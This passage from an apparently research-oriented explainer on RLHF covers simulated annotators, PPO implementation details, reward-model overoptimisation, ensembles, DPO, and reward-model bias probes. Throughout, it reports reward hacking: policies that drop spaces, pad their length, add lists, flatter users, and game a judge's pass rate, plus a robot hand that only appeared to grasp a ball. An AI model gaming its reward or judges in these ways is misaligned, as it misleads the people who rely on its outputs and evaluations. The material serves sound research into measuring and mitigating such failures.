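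Dubois and colleagues also found that suitable KL penalties differed between simulated and human data. Label noise can cause such a difference because it shrinks the score gaps between responses. If everyone prefers the plain account of the sky, reversing 25% of the labels leaves a 75% preference, which corresponds to a score gap of only log 3, or about 1.1. With smaller gaps, the KL penalty must also be smaller to move the policy equally far.

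A realistic annotator is also a poor source of training data. When humans judged the outputs, a policy trained on the noisy pool won 43% of comparisons, no better than the 44% it won before preference training. Training on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt raised the win rate to 50%, and training on human comparisons raised it to 55%. The noisy pool is therefore better suited to comparing methods, and a consistent annotator to training a model for use.

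The human check cost about $3,000 for the training comparisons and $242 for each model evaluated. Most training runs took less than two hours on a machine with eight data-centre processors. The validation covers only short, simple requests and one starting model. Its crowdworkers qualified by agreeing with the researchers on at least 70% of test questions. The simulated annotators also favoured whichever response came first and responses from their own model.

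Simulated labels have since become cheaper. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) put the price at one or two cents per pair, including the text, compared with about $1.30 for a human comparison. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each kind of data. At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data. At $13,000, human data beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but never on summarisation. An AI judge scored the models and may have favoured those trained on another AI's choices.

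### A full pipeline on small open models

Using public human comparisons also removes the cost of annotation. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) used data released by Stiennon and colleagues to reproduce OpenAI's summarisation work. They ran supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and PPO on Pythia, a family of open models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They used the same learning rate for every stage and ran each size four times, changing only the random seed. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time.

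The paper documents more than 20 implementation details, and getting some of them wrong can ruin a run without causing an error message. For example, each summary should finish with a special end token. Many programs use the same token to pad short texts to a common length, and training ignores padding, so the model never learns to end its summaries. Using a separate padding token solves this.

The reward model also needs the end token, because it learns to give a meaningful score only there. For one summary, it produced −1.83 two tokens before the end and 0.65 at the end. A summary that the length limit cuts off has no valid score, so Huang and colleagues give it −1. This works as a penalty because they first shift the scores so that human-written summaries average zero. If ordinary summaries scored around −10, the same rule would reward the policy for never finishing.

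Huang and colleagues also disable dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, in all three stages. Before PPO's first update, each token's new and recorded probabilities should be equal. Dropout makes them differ even though no weight has changed, so PPO responds to changes that never happened. It makes the estimate of KL divergence unreliable for the same reason.

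Some programs divide the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation. This scaling led to shorter summaries, which the judge preferred less often. Among summaries of similar length, scaling made little difference to the judge's preferences. A researcher who ignored length would have concluded that scaling made the summaries worse.

Two of the four 1-billion-parameter PPO runs had higher rewards than the others, but GPT-3.5 chose their summaries over the references less than 20% of the time. The policies had learned to run words together without spaces. Researchers can measure this kind of overoptimisation with gold and proxy reward models.

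Huang and colleagues used eight H100 processors. The four models in a 1-billion-parameter PPO run take up about 40 gigabytes of memory, so a researcher could repeat that part on one H100, though more slowly. The main limitation is that the task uses summaries of about 50 tokens, which are quick to generate and easy to judge, and a pipeline that works for them may not work for long answers.

### Errors that nobody programmed

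The general objection to simulated annotators is that they lack any human errors their designers didn't think to program. Randomly reversing some of their choices can match how often people disagree with themselves, but people's inconsistent answers lean to one side. In two datasets that *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* examines, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. Random reversals wouldn't produce such a shift, because they weaken a majority without systematically pushing it to the other side.

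A model that varies as much as human annotators do may still be a poor substitute for them, because its preferences can differ from theirs. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) measures how much of an evaluator's behaviour cannot be explained by any consistent set of preferences. The figure was 1.25 for people, 1.14 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.32 for GPT-4o. Llama was closer to people on this measure, but its preferences were about five times as far from people's as GPT-4o's were.

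Imitating particular people is harder still. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) gave language models examples of one evaluator's past judgements and had them predict new ones. Their accuracy averaged 48% on harmlessness and 51% on helpfulness, compared with 45% and 50% without the examples and 33% for guessing. These averages include poor settings as well as good ones, but they give little support to experiments that use prompts as stand-ins for real individuals.

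Simulated feedback is better at showing that a method fails than that it works. A method that breaks down when 10% of simulated labels are wrong will probably also break down with people who make those mistakes and others. A method that passes may still fail on kinds of errors the simulation left out. The simulation doesn't have to match people on every label, as long as it preserves the conclusion the researcher wants to draw. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators got many individual pairs wrong but still ranked the methods almost correctly. A small study can check its own simulation by repeating its most important comparison with people.

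Researchers can also test the annotator itself. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 examples. They then leave out one person at a time and check, for each example, whether the model or that person agrees better with the rest. The model wins against that person if

$$\rho_{\text{model}} > \rho_{\text{person}} - \varepsilon$$

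by a statistically significant margin. Each ρ is the share of examples on which that annotator does at least as well as the other, and ε is an allowance for the model's lower cost. With ε = 0.15, a model with a share of 80% could win against a person with 85%. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some prompt. This doesn't show that any particular model is suitable for a new task, so each study needs its own test. *AltRA-Test* (2026) doesn't require the same people to label every example. It tests whether agreement within a panel drops when a model replaces some of the panel's members, and about 100 examples are often enough. But it can't detect errors that the model shares with people, and a pass means little if the people barely agree with each other.

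Filtering can improve synthetic labels but make the data less realistic. In *PADMÉ* (2026), AI filters raised the agreement between synthetic labels and the human majority from 73.3% to 84.6%. Agreement among the people also rose, from 0.47 to 0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect. People therefore disagreed less about the pairs the filters kept, and a study of disagreement would need the pairs they removed.

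### Controls for a small study

A small study needs several runs with different random seeds, because a serious failure may appear in only some of them. If half of all runs collapse, as with the 1-billion-parameter summarisers, one run has a 50% chance of missing the problem and four runs have a 6% chance. The researcher should report every run. *B-Pref* averages the middle half of its results, which summarises typical performance well but can hide an occasional collapse.

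The judge should have no part in training, either as the reward model or as the model that labelled the data, and preferably should not be related to either, because AI judges tend to favour their own responses. Banerjee and colleagues used a Qwen model for labelling and an OpenAI model for judging. Two of the researchers also judged 50 of the same helpfulness comparisons. The AI judge agreed with one of them 72% of the time and with the other 76%, while the two researchers agreed with each other 80% of the time. With 50 comparisons, each figure has a standard error of about 6 points, so this check can catch a bad judge but can't show that a judge is as good as a person.

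Researchers can combine several judges into a panel. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), a panel of three models gave one chatbot a 66% win rate over another, close to the 63% from human annotators. The panel and the annotators agreed on only 74% of the individual pairs, but most of the disagreements cancelled out. Whether the judges are models or people, the study should also compare responses of similar length.

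Baselines need as much tuning as the new method. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings for a new method and one for the baseline, and scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. Even if the settings make no difference, the best of the 20 will score about 1.9 points too high on average. Lee and colleagues tuned every algorithm separately for each task. A researcher with less computing power can give each method the same number of trials, choose the settings on validation data, and then rerun them with new seeds.

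## What goes wrong when a model is optimised against a learned reward?

Optimising too hard against a reward model makes a policy's responses worse even as their scores keep rising. This overoptimisation is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Stiennon and colleagues observed it in summarisation, as did Huang and colleagues, whose policies learned to leave out the spaces between words.

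Predicting when the decline will start is harder, because a researcher would have to know the true quality of the responses at many stages of optimisation and for many reward models. Collecting that many human judgements would cost far too much.

### The gold-and-proxy experiment

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of annotators.

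1. A policy from the GPT-3 family, fresh from supervised fine-tuning, wrote pairs of responses to a wide range of instructions.
2. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the response it scored higher as chosen. The researchers held out 10% of the pairs for testing.
3. Proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from these labels.
4. The researchers optimised against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or PPO, and scored the resulting responses with both the proxy and the gold model.

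They then shifted all the scores so that the starting policy's average score was zero, and rescaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. As optimisation went on, the proxy scores kept climbing, while the gold scores rose and then fell.

### The shape of the curve

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fit the gold score well:

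$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α measures how quickly optimisation raises the gold score at first, and β measures how strongly the proxy's errors then lower it. (This β is separate from the KL penalty.) Both α and β depend on the proxy.

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, with a value of α²/4β. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 147 samples per prompt and gives a gold score of 1. The peak is broad. Sixteen samples already give 0.90 and 1,000 still give 0.95, but 60,000 give only 0.66. The gold score would return to zero at d = 4, twice the distance of the peak, but that would take about 24 million samples, so best-of-n rarely lowers the score that far in practice.

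For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at a distance of 2.7, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 7.4, and the gold score there is 1.36. The formula can't hold at the start of training, because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

The researchers found both formulas by trying several forms and keeping the ones that fitted, not by deriving them from a theory. However, they chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 samples, and it still predicted the gold scores when they ran one with up to 60,000.

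The two curves are not directly comparable, because PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. Each PPO update starts from an already altered policy, while best-of-n only picks among the starting policy's own responses. Some of the change in a PPO policy is also unrelated to reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached a higher peak gold score.

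Repeating the best-of-n half of this experiment takes less sampling than it might seem to, because one pool of responses gives the whole curve. Draw N responses to a prompt and sort them by proxy score. The response in place i, counting from the bottom, is the best of a random subset of n with probability

$$\binom{i-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{N}{n}$$

With three responses and n = 2, the top response wins in two of the three possible subsets and the middle one wins in the third. Averaging the gold scores, with each response weighted by the fraction of subsets it wins, gives the expected gold score for every n up to N.

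### What moves the peak

Larger proxies were more robust. With the data and the policy fixed, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly linearly with the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed. In the best-of-n example above, lowering β from 0.25 to 0.2 moves the peak from 147 samples to about 1,400 and raises its height from 1 to 1.25.

More comparisons helped too, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, and optimising against them gained little. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped much more than making four passes over the same ones, which did no better than a single pass. A small study that trains its proxy on 1,000 pairs may therefore find almost no effect. The exact threshold is less certain, because Gao and colleagues expected larger models to need fewer comparisons and mention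 that other results inside OpenAI disagreed with theirs on this point.

Policy size had surprisingly little effect on over-optimisation, though a more capable policy might be expected to exploit the proxy's errors sooner. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy started out better and gained less from optimisation. The comparison covers only two sizes, which is too few to establish a trend.

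The KL penalty result challenges standard practice the most. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's strength and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, as ending the run sooner would have done. The penalty did raise the *proxy* score at a given KL divergence, so it would have seemed helpful to anyone who looked only at the proxy. The researchers warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings, and they left the penalty out of all their other PPO runs.

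Collecting fresh labels along the way should help more. If optimisation is split into k equal stages, with a new proxy for each, and if α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the formula predicts a gain of βd log k. In the reinforcement learning example, one replacement halfway would raise the gold score at d = 2.7 from 1.36 to 2.30. Gao and colleagues derived this gain but did not test it, and it can't keep growing indefinitely with k.

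### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the proxy is the obvious suspect. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score X plus an independent error Z, both normally distributed around zero. Among responses with a proxy score of s, the average gold score is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z = s] = s\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

If the gold score and the proxy's error have equal variance, responses with a proxy score of 4 have an average gold score of 2. The gold score is lower because selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for errors that raise it. The average gold score still increases with the proxy score, reaching 3 at a proxy score of 6. Well-behaved noise can therefore explain why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but not why it falls.

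Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. Suppose nearly every explanation of the sky's colour in the data has between 15 and 80 words, and the longer ones tend to be better because the shortest leave out scattering. A reward model that learns "longer is better" will rank most pairs of these explanations correctly. But it will give its highest score to an 800-word explanation, which is longer than readers want.

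Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, checked this explanation on responses that policies wrote during reinforcement learning. They separated familiar responses, in which every token was plausible in its context given the reward model's training data, from unfamiliar ones. The proxy agreed with the gold model about 75.9% of the time on familiar responses, much as it did on held-out pairs, but 58.1% of the time on unfamiliar ones. The share of unfamiliar responses grew as training went on.

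### A collapse with five responses

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand, in which a policy can produce only five responses.

| Response | Chance under the starting policy | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30% | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| C | 16% | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| D | 3.5% | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| E | 0.5% | 0.1 | 1.00 |

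The learned reward is nearly right about the three common responses but badly wrong about the two rare ones. In best-of-n sampling, the winner is C or a response with a lower learned reward with probability 0.96ⁿ, because each draw has a 96% chance of being one of these. The winner is A or B with probability 0.8ⁿ, so C wins with probability 0.96ⁿ − 0.8ⁿ. The same subtraction gives the other responses' chances of winning.

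| Samples | Chance of C | Chance of D or E | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 4% | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 55% | 28% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 7% | 93% | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 1,024 | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The true reward more than doubles, peaking at eight samples, and then falls to a third of its starting value. An ordinary accuracy test would give almost no warning of this fall, because the learned reward correctly ranks 94% of pairs of different responses drawn from the starting policy. Someone who read 100 responses from that policy would have a 61% chance of not seeing E.

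The true reward doesn't always rise before it falls. Wahi also tries a learned reward whose big error is on A, the most common response, which it scores at 0.90. The true reward then declines from the start. Whether it rises first depends on where the errors lie relative to the responses that optimisation favours.

### Longer answers, more lists, more flattery

In real models, overoptimisation often first appears as a repeated pattern in their output. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) compared the text that policies wrote after PPO with the human preference data used to train the reward models. On a dialogue task, the share of answers in list format rose to about 50%. In the preference data it was about 8% for both chosen and rejected responses, so counting the lists in each group would not have revealed a preference for them.

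Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, although annotators had chosen summaries only slightly longer than the ones they rejected. The longest string of characters shared with the original post also doubled. When the reward measured factual consistency instead, the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a summary that states little is unlikely to contradict the post.

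A researcher can easily track length, formatting and copying during training, and a sharp change in any of them is a reason to read some responses. Optimising against a language-model judge can produce similar habits. Wahi describes a revised prompt that adopted vocabulary that a judge tended to reward, which raised the judge's pass rate for a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system was no more precise at finding defects, which was its real task.

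Flattery is harder to detect. Suppose a user writes, "I think the sky is blue because it reflects the sea," and annotators tend to choose responses that agree. A reward model that fits their choices perfectly will reward agreement, and training will produce more of it. The gold-and-proxy method can't detect this, because a gold model trained on the same kind of judgements would also reward agreement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people want. They mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as though it was grasping a ball.

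Measuring flattery requires questions with known answers. One simple test is to state a false belief in the prompt, as in the example about the sea, and count how often the policy endorses it before and after training.

### Do several reward models help?

If reward models make different mistakes, a response that gets too high a score from one will probably not get too high a score from the rest. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this with openly available models. Their policy was a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, and their proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The gold model was AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human preferences. They also ran a version with 25% of the labels reversed, because real annotators disagree.

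Each ensemble had five proxies, which saw the same data in a different order and started from different random heads. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance,

$$R = \bar{r} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}(r_i-\bar{r})^2$$

Suppose five proxies score two accounts of the sky. The first account gets 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and the second gets 2.5 from every proxy. The first has the higher mean, 3 against 2.5, because one proxy gave it a 7. Its lowest score is 2, and the variance penalty with λ = 0.5 reduces its mean from 3 to 1. The second account scores 2.5 under both cautious rules, so both rules pick it.

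With best-of-n sampling up to 12,500 samples, neither cautious rule led to overoptimisation, but the plain mean did when the labels were noisy. With 44-million-parameter proxies, all three rules beat single reward models, by about 30% in final gold score with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. In PPO, the cautious rules reduced the decline in gold score, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 removed it with no visible loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which also held back the policy's improvement. Four or five proxies were enough, and the fifth added little.

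The small proxies take little compute, but generating and scoring 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours of processor time. Stopping at 1,000 responses per prompt would cut that to roughly 56 hours and still pass the peak in many cases.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per size for every task. The accuracy of these reward models on held-out pairs differed by only about a percentage point. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time.

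Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately. With best-of-n sampling on Reddit summaries and the largest reward models, summaries chosen using a single reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining and 90% for an ensemble of separately pretrained models. Most small laboratories can't pretrain five models, but they might get a similar benefit by combining reward models built on different public base models.

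None of this got rid of the lists, the doubled length or the copying. They appeared in policies trained on the ensemble much as they did in policies trained on its members, because all the members rewarded them. Far from the training data, the reward models erred in the same direction. How much the policies appeared to decline also depended on the judge. Eisenstein and colleagues mainly used a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. When they switched to a language model that had not been trained on those data, the policies appeared to decline more.

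The two studies differ most in their labels. In Coste and colleagues' study, the reward models' errors came largely from random label noise and random training differences, which averaging can remove. Human preference data also contain regularities that lead every model to make the same errors. An ensemble that appears to solve the problem in a gold-and-proxy experiment may therefore solve only part of it with real annotators.

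### What an ensemble can and cannot remove

Monteiro Paes and colleagues (2026) prove that if the errors of n reward models are independent and average out to zero, a policy trained on their mean approaches the policy trained on the gold reward. The shortfall shrinks like 1/√n, so four times as many reward models halve it. If the reward models share a bias, the policy instead approaches the one that the biased reward would produce, and adding more models makes this outcome more reliable.

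Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the limit as a number of independent judges. If J judges have errors of equal size, and each pair of errors has an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as accurate as that of

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. In one test with real reward models, four were worth about 1.5. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, and at that correlation even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.8.

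Disagreement among the judges can't reveal the part of their error that they share. Suppose all five judges give an 800-word account of the sky a score of 5. It may deserve a 5, or it may deserve a 2 and all five overrated it by 3. The scores are the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires evidence from outside the ensemble. Any rule that relies on disagreement as a warning sign, including the variance penalty, has this weakness.

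Afrin and Shihab also measured the benefit on school mathematics problems with answers that a program could check. A model with 360 million parameters made 32 attempts at each problem, and the judges picked one. Averaging the scores of five judges, rather than using a single judge, raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points and reduced the overestimate of the picked response's quality by 0.107. No more complex way of combining the scores was clearly better at picking answers than the plain mean. The five judges together still picked a correct answer only 10% of the time, although about 40% of the problems had one among the attempts. The attempts came from a very weak model, so the benefit could be quite different with a stronger one.

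### Overoptimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) still found much the same curve in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven strengths of the KL constraint. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

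As the constraint loosened, the win rate rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, with the win rate in place of the gold score. A simple quadratic in d also fitted well, so we can't determine from these data which shape is correct. With loose constraints, many runs were at their best after a quarter of the training data and got worse from there, so a researcher who saves only the final model would miss the best one.

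The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its starting point and began to decline almost at once. The decline was milder at 6.9 billion parameters and nearly disappeared with IPO, probably because IPO's loss discourages very wide gaps. The accuracy of a policy's implicit reward at ranking pairs was almost unrelated to how well the policy wrote, so it is not a useful guide to when to stop training.

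Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how weakly the preference pairs constrain the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain two comparisons: one annotator chose A over B, and another chose B over A. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, DPO's loss is minimised whenever the trained policy does too. A policy that gives each of them 50% therefore has the same loss as one that gives each 0.1% and puts the other 99.8% on C, which nobody has judged. In a toy task with three actions at each step and a single preference to learn from, all three methods shifted substantial probability onto sequences outside the data.

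Length was again the most visible symptom, and the 1-billion-parameter model relied on it much more than the larger ones. When Rafailov and colleagues corrected the loss for length, the policy won more often among summaries of similar length, but it still overoptimised, possibly more than before. Removing one easy feature seems to let the policy exploit others.

### Keeping the policy on familiar ground

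A KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, but this only roughly keeps it where the reward model is reliable. Dai and colleagues try to do the latter directly. Their reward model keeps its original output layer alongside the scoring head and learns to predict the next token of the responses in its training data. During PPO, any token to which this layer assigns too low a probability gets the lowest possible value, however high the final score. Other tokens keep their values, so the policy can still move far from its starting point as long as its responses resemble those in the reward model's training data.

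The tests of the method used an 8-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter policy. At all three proxy sizes, the gold score kept rising and ended higher than with any of five alternatives, which included a KL penalty and two kinds of ensemble. Most of the alternatives overoptimised. The method adds negligible memory and computation because the two output layers share one model. However, it depends on the reward model being right about familiar text, so it would not correct a bias towards flattery that the annotators had put into the data.

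*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues for both improving the reward and limiting how hard it is optimised, since limits don't repair a faulty reward and even a better one fails under unlimited optimisation. Researchers still have to decide how far to optimise, and they can't tell from the proxy score. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) proposes using a small number of true judgements to decide. It combines several models when choosing among responses, and sets their weights on a few prompts for which the gold score is available. A researcher can apply the same idea to a training run by saving the policy at regular intervals, having people compare a few hundred responses from each saved version, and keeping the version they like best.

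## What can be learned from reward models that already exist?

A researcher can learn a lot about a reward model just by giving it text and reading the scores, although measuring overoptimisation requires an optimisation run. Many reward models are free to download. Studying them this way requires no policy, little or no training and sometimes no annotators, so most of the work is choosing which texts to score.

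### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoided that choice by scoring every token in each model's vocabulary as a response to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They tested ten leading reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Models built on Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, have about 256,000. Both vocabularies include word fragments, emoji and pieces of code. Scoring each response takes one short pass through the model, so a full search with a 2-billion-parameter model should take only minutes on a data-centre processor.

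Two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data ranked tokens very differently. The Gemma-based model's top tokens included "love", "wonder" and "sonder" (the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own). The Llama-based model ranked "freedom" first, with "opportunity" and "discovery" also near the top. Its lowest-scoring tokens were mostly pieces of code, but the second-lowest was "homosexuals". The Gemma-based model's lowest-scoring tokens were mostly slurs and words for violence, and included "blacks".

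Christian and colleagues suspect that words for identity groups appear mainly in the unsafe or rejected responses of the training data, and that the reward models therefore learned to penalise the words themselves. They couldn't test this because developers document their training data poorly.

Reward models can be compared with people using data from a website where volunteers choose which of two things, people or concepts from Wikipedia they rank higher. The site had collected 1.8 million comparisons of more than 7,000 items. A typical reward model ordered about 65% of pairs the same way as the volunteers, while two reward models agreed with each other on about 78%. Five of the models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and another ranked "Sports bra" first. Volunteers ranked "Black people" about 203rd, but the average rank among the reward models was 6,591st. The volunteers are not a representative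 sample, and a bare phrase gives a reward model no context, but it is hard to dismiss a gap of more than 6,000 places on those grounds.

Changing "greatest" to "worst" in the prompt did not simply reverse the ranking. On the "greatest" prompt, eight of the ten models distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones. Only five showed the opposite pattern on the "worst" prompt. Some responses, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. Christian and colleagues compare this to framing effects in people, and suggest that asking annotators which response is better may leave a reward model insensitive to differences between bad responses. This is speculative, because picking the better of two responses also identifies the worse one, so the wording matters only if it changes people's choices.

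Common words scored higher than rare ones in seven to ten of the models, depending on the prompt. Positive words are more common in English, which could explain the effect on the positive prompts. After controlling for how positive each word is, the effect remained in eight models for "worst", five for "greatest" and two for "best", so the evidence is strong only for the "worst" prompt. A reward model with this bias would push a policy towards generic text.

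Nobody can score every longer response, since there are about 17 quadrillion possible sequences of three Gemma tokens. Christian and colleagues instead used an algorithm that swaps one token at a time and uses the gradient of the reward to find promising swaps. For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, it found "LOVE" between two markers for bold text, which scored 9.0, nearly double the 4.6 for the word alone.

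### Values inherited from the base model

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" came from two models and one prompt, so it could have been an accident. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this with 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They scored words from a list that psychologists use to measure two kinds of value. Agency concerns individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and communion concerns relationships ("love", "friends").

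On the positive prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based ones did. Both differences reversed on the negative prompts, so the scores depended on the prompt as well as the word. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with an average of 3.7 against 2.3. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words.

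The same split appeared in the probabilities that the underlying language models assign to these words, even before instruction tuning. To look for differences without a word list, the researchers treated one language model as if it were a trained version of the other. As in DPO, the log of the ratio of their probabilities then acts as an implicit reward. The raw ratio exaggerates differences on tokens that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it by the average probability:

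$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,\log\frac{q}{p}$$

If Gemma answers "Love" 60% of the time (p) and Llama 20% (q), the score is 0.4 × log(1/3), or −0.44. A meaningless token with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a trillion has a log-ratio of −6.9, but its weighted score is practically zero.

Of the 85,517 tokens that the two vocabularies share, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the second lowest, above only a formatting marker. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size.

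Published reward models differ in many ways besides their base model, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own, changing only that and the data.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Base models | Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, both instruction-tuned |
| Data | About 77,000 Skywork pairs, or 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 pairs from a separate collection, Unified Feedback |
| Loss | Bradley–Terry |
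| What is trained | Low-rank corrections of rank 32 |
| Length of training | Two passes |
| Batch and learning rate | 16 pairs, 10⁻⁵ |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens |
| Saved versions | One every 1,000 updates |

They ran the full token search on each saved version. With the Skywork data, the gap between the two reward models narrowed over the first four saved versions, then levelled off without closing. Individual words moved as one would expect if training were pulling the models together. "Choice" rose and "neighbors" fell in the Gemma-based model's ranking, while "families" rose and "accuracy" fell in the Llama-based model's.

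The source of the data made little difference, but the amount mattered. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to narrow the gap between Llama and Gemma. A third base model, Qwen 2.5 3B, leaned towards communion more strongly than Gemma did, and its gap with Llama did not narrow at all during training on 106,000 pairs of Skywork data.

Some published Llama- and Gemma-based reward models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. But their developers used a training method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and this method may also preserve the base model's preferences.

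These experiments measure one-word responses and two kinds of value, and the trained models had only 2 or 3 billion parameters. A lean towards "freedom" may matter little when a reward model compares two full explanations of why the sky is blue. The experiments also don't show how much of the difference would carry over to a policy. The saved models and code are public, so a small laboratory could test longer responses or other values without repeating the training.

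### Changing one feature of a response

A counterfactual test changes one feature of a response, such as its length, keeps the rest as similar as possible and scores both versions. Just comparing long responses with short ones can't show whether length itself raises the score, because long responses often contain more information.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward models on five features of responses: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. The models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the Skywork data. For each feature, a language model rewrote 100 responses to exaggerate it, then rewrote the results to remove it. The test compares the two rewrites because a rewrite can differ from the original in ways unrelated to the feature, such as polish. Three people also judged each pair.

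The reward models and language-model judges disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average. For the reward models, the rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for lists, which people liked too. Counting how often a model picks the exaggerated version is not enough to detect these disagreements. The reward models chose flattering responses about as often as people did, yet they disagreed with the majority on about 41% of the individual pairs. Three commercial language models used as judges chose the flattering response 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A researcher who uses such a judge to label data may therefore get labels that favor flattery more than people do.

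Part of the problem was visible in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one response used a list, that response was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe these labels as human preferences, but AI models supplied most of the labels in that dataset, so the preference for lists and jargon may not have started with people.

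The remedy was to add pairs in which the rejected response has an exaggerated feature and the chosen one doesn't, then continue training. The reward models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, with RewardBench scores nearly unchanged. It rose by 4.7 points for lists and 3.8 for flattery, which they had not been overrating. With 100 pairs per feature, changes that small could be due to chance, but they are a reason to measure a bias before correcting it.

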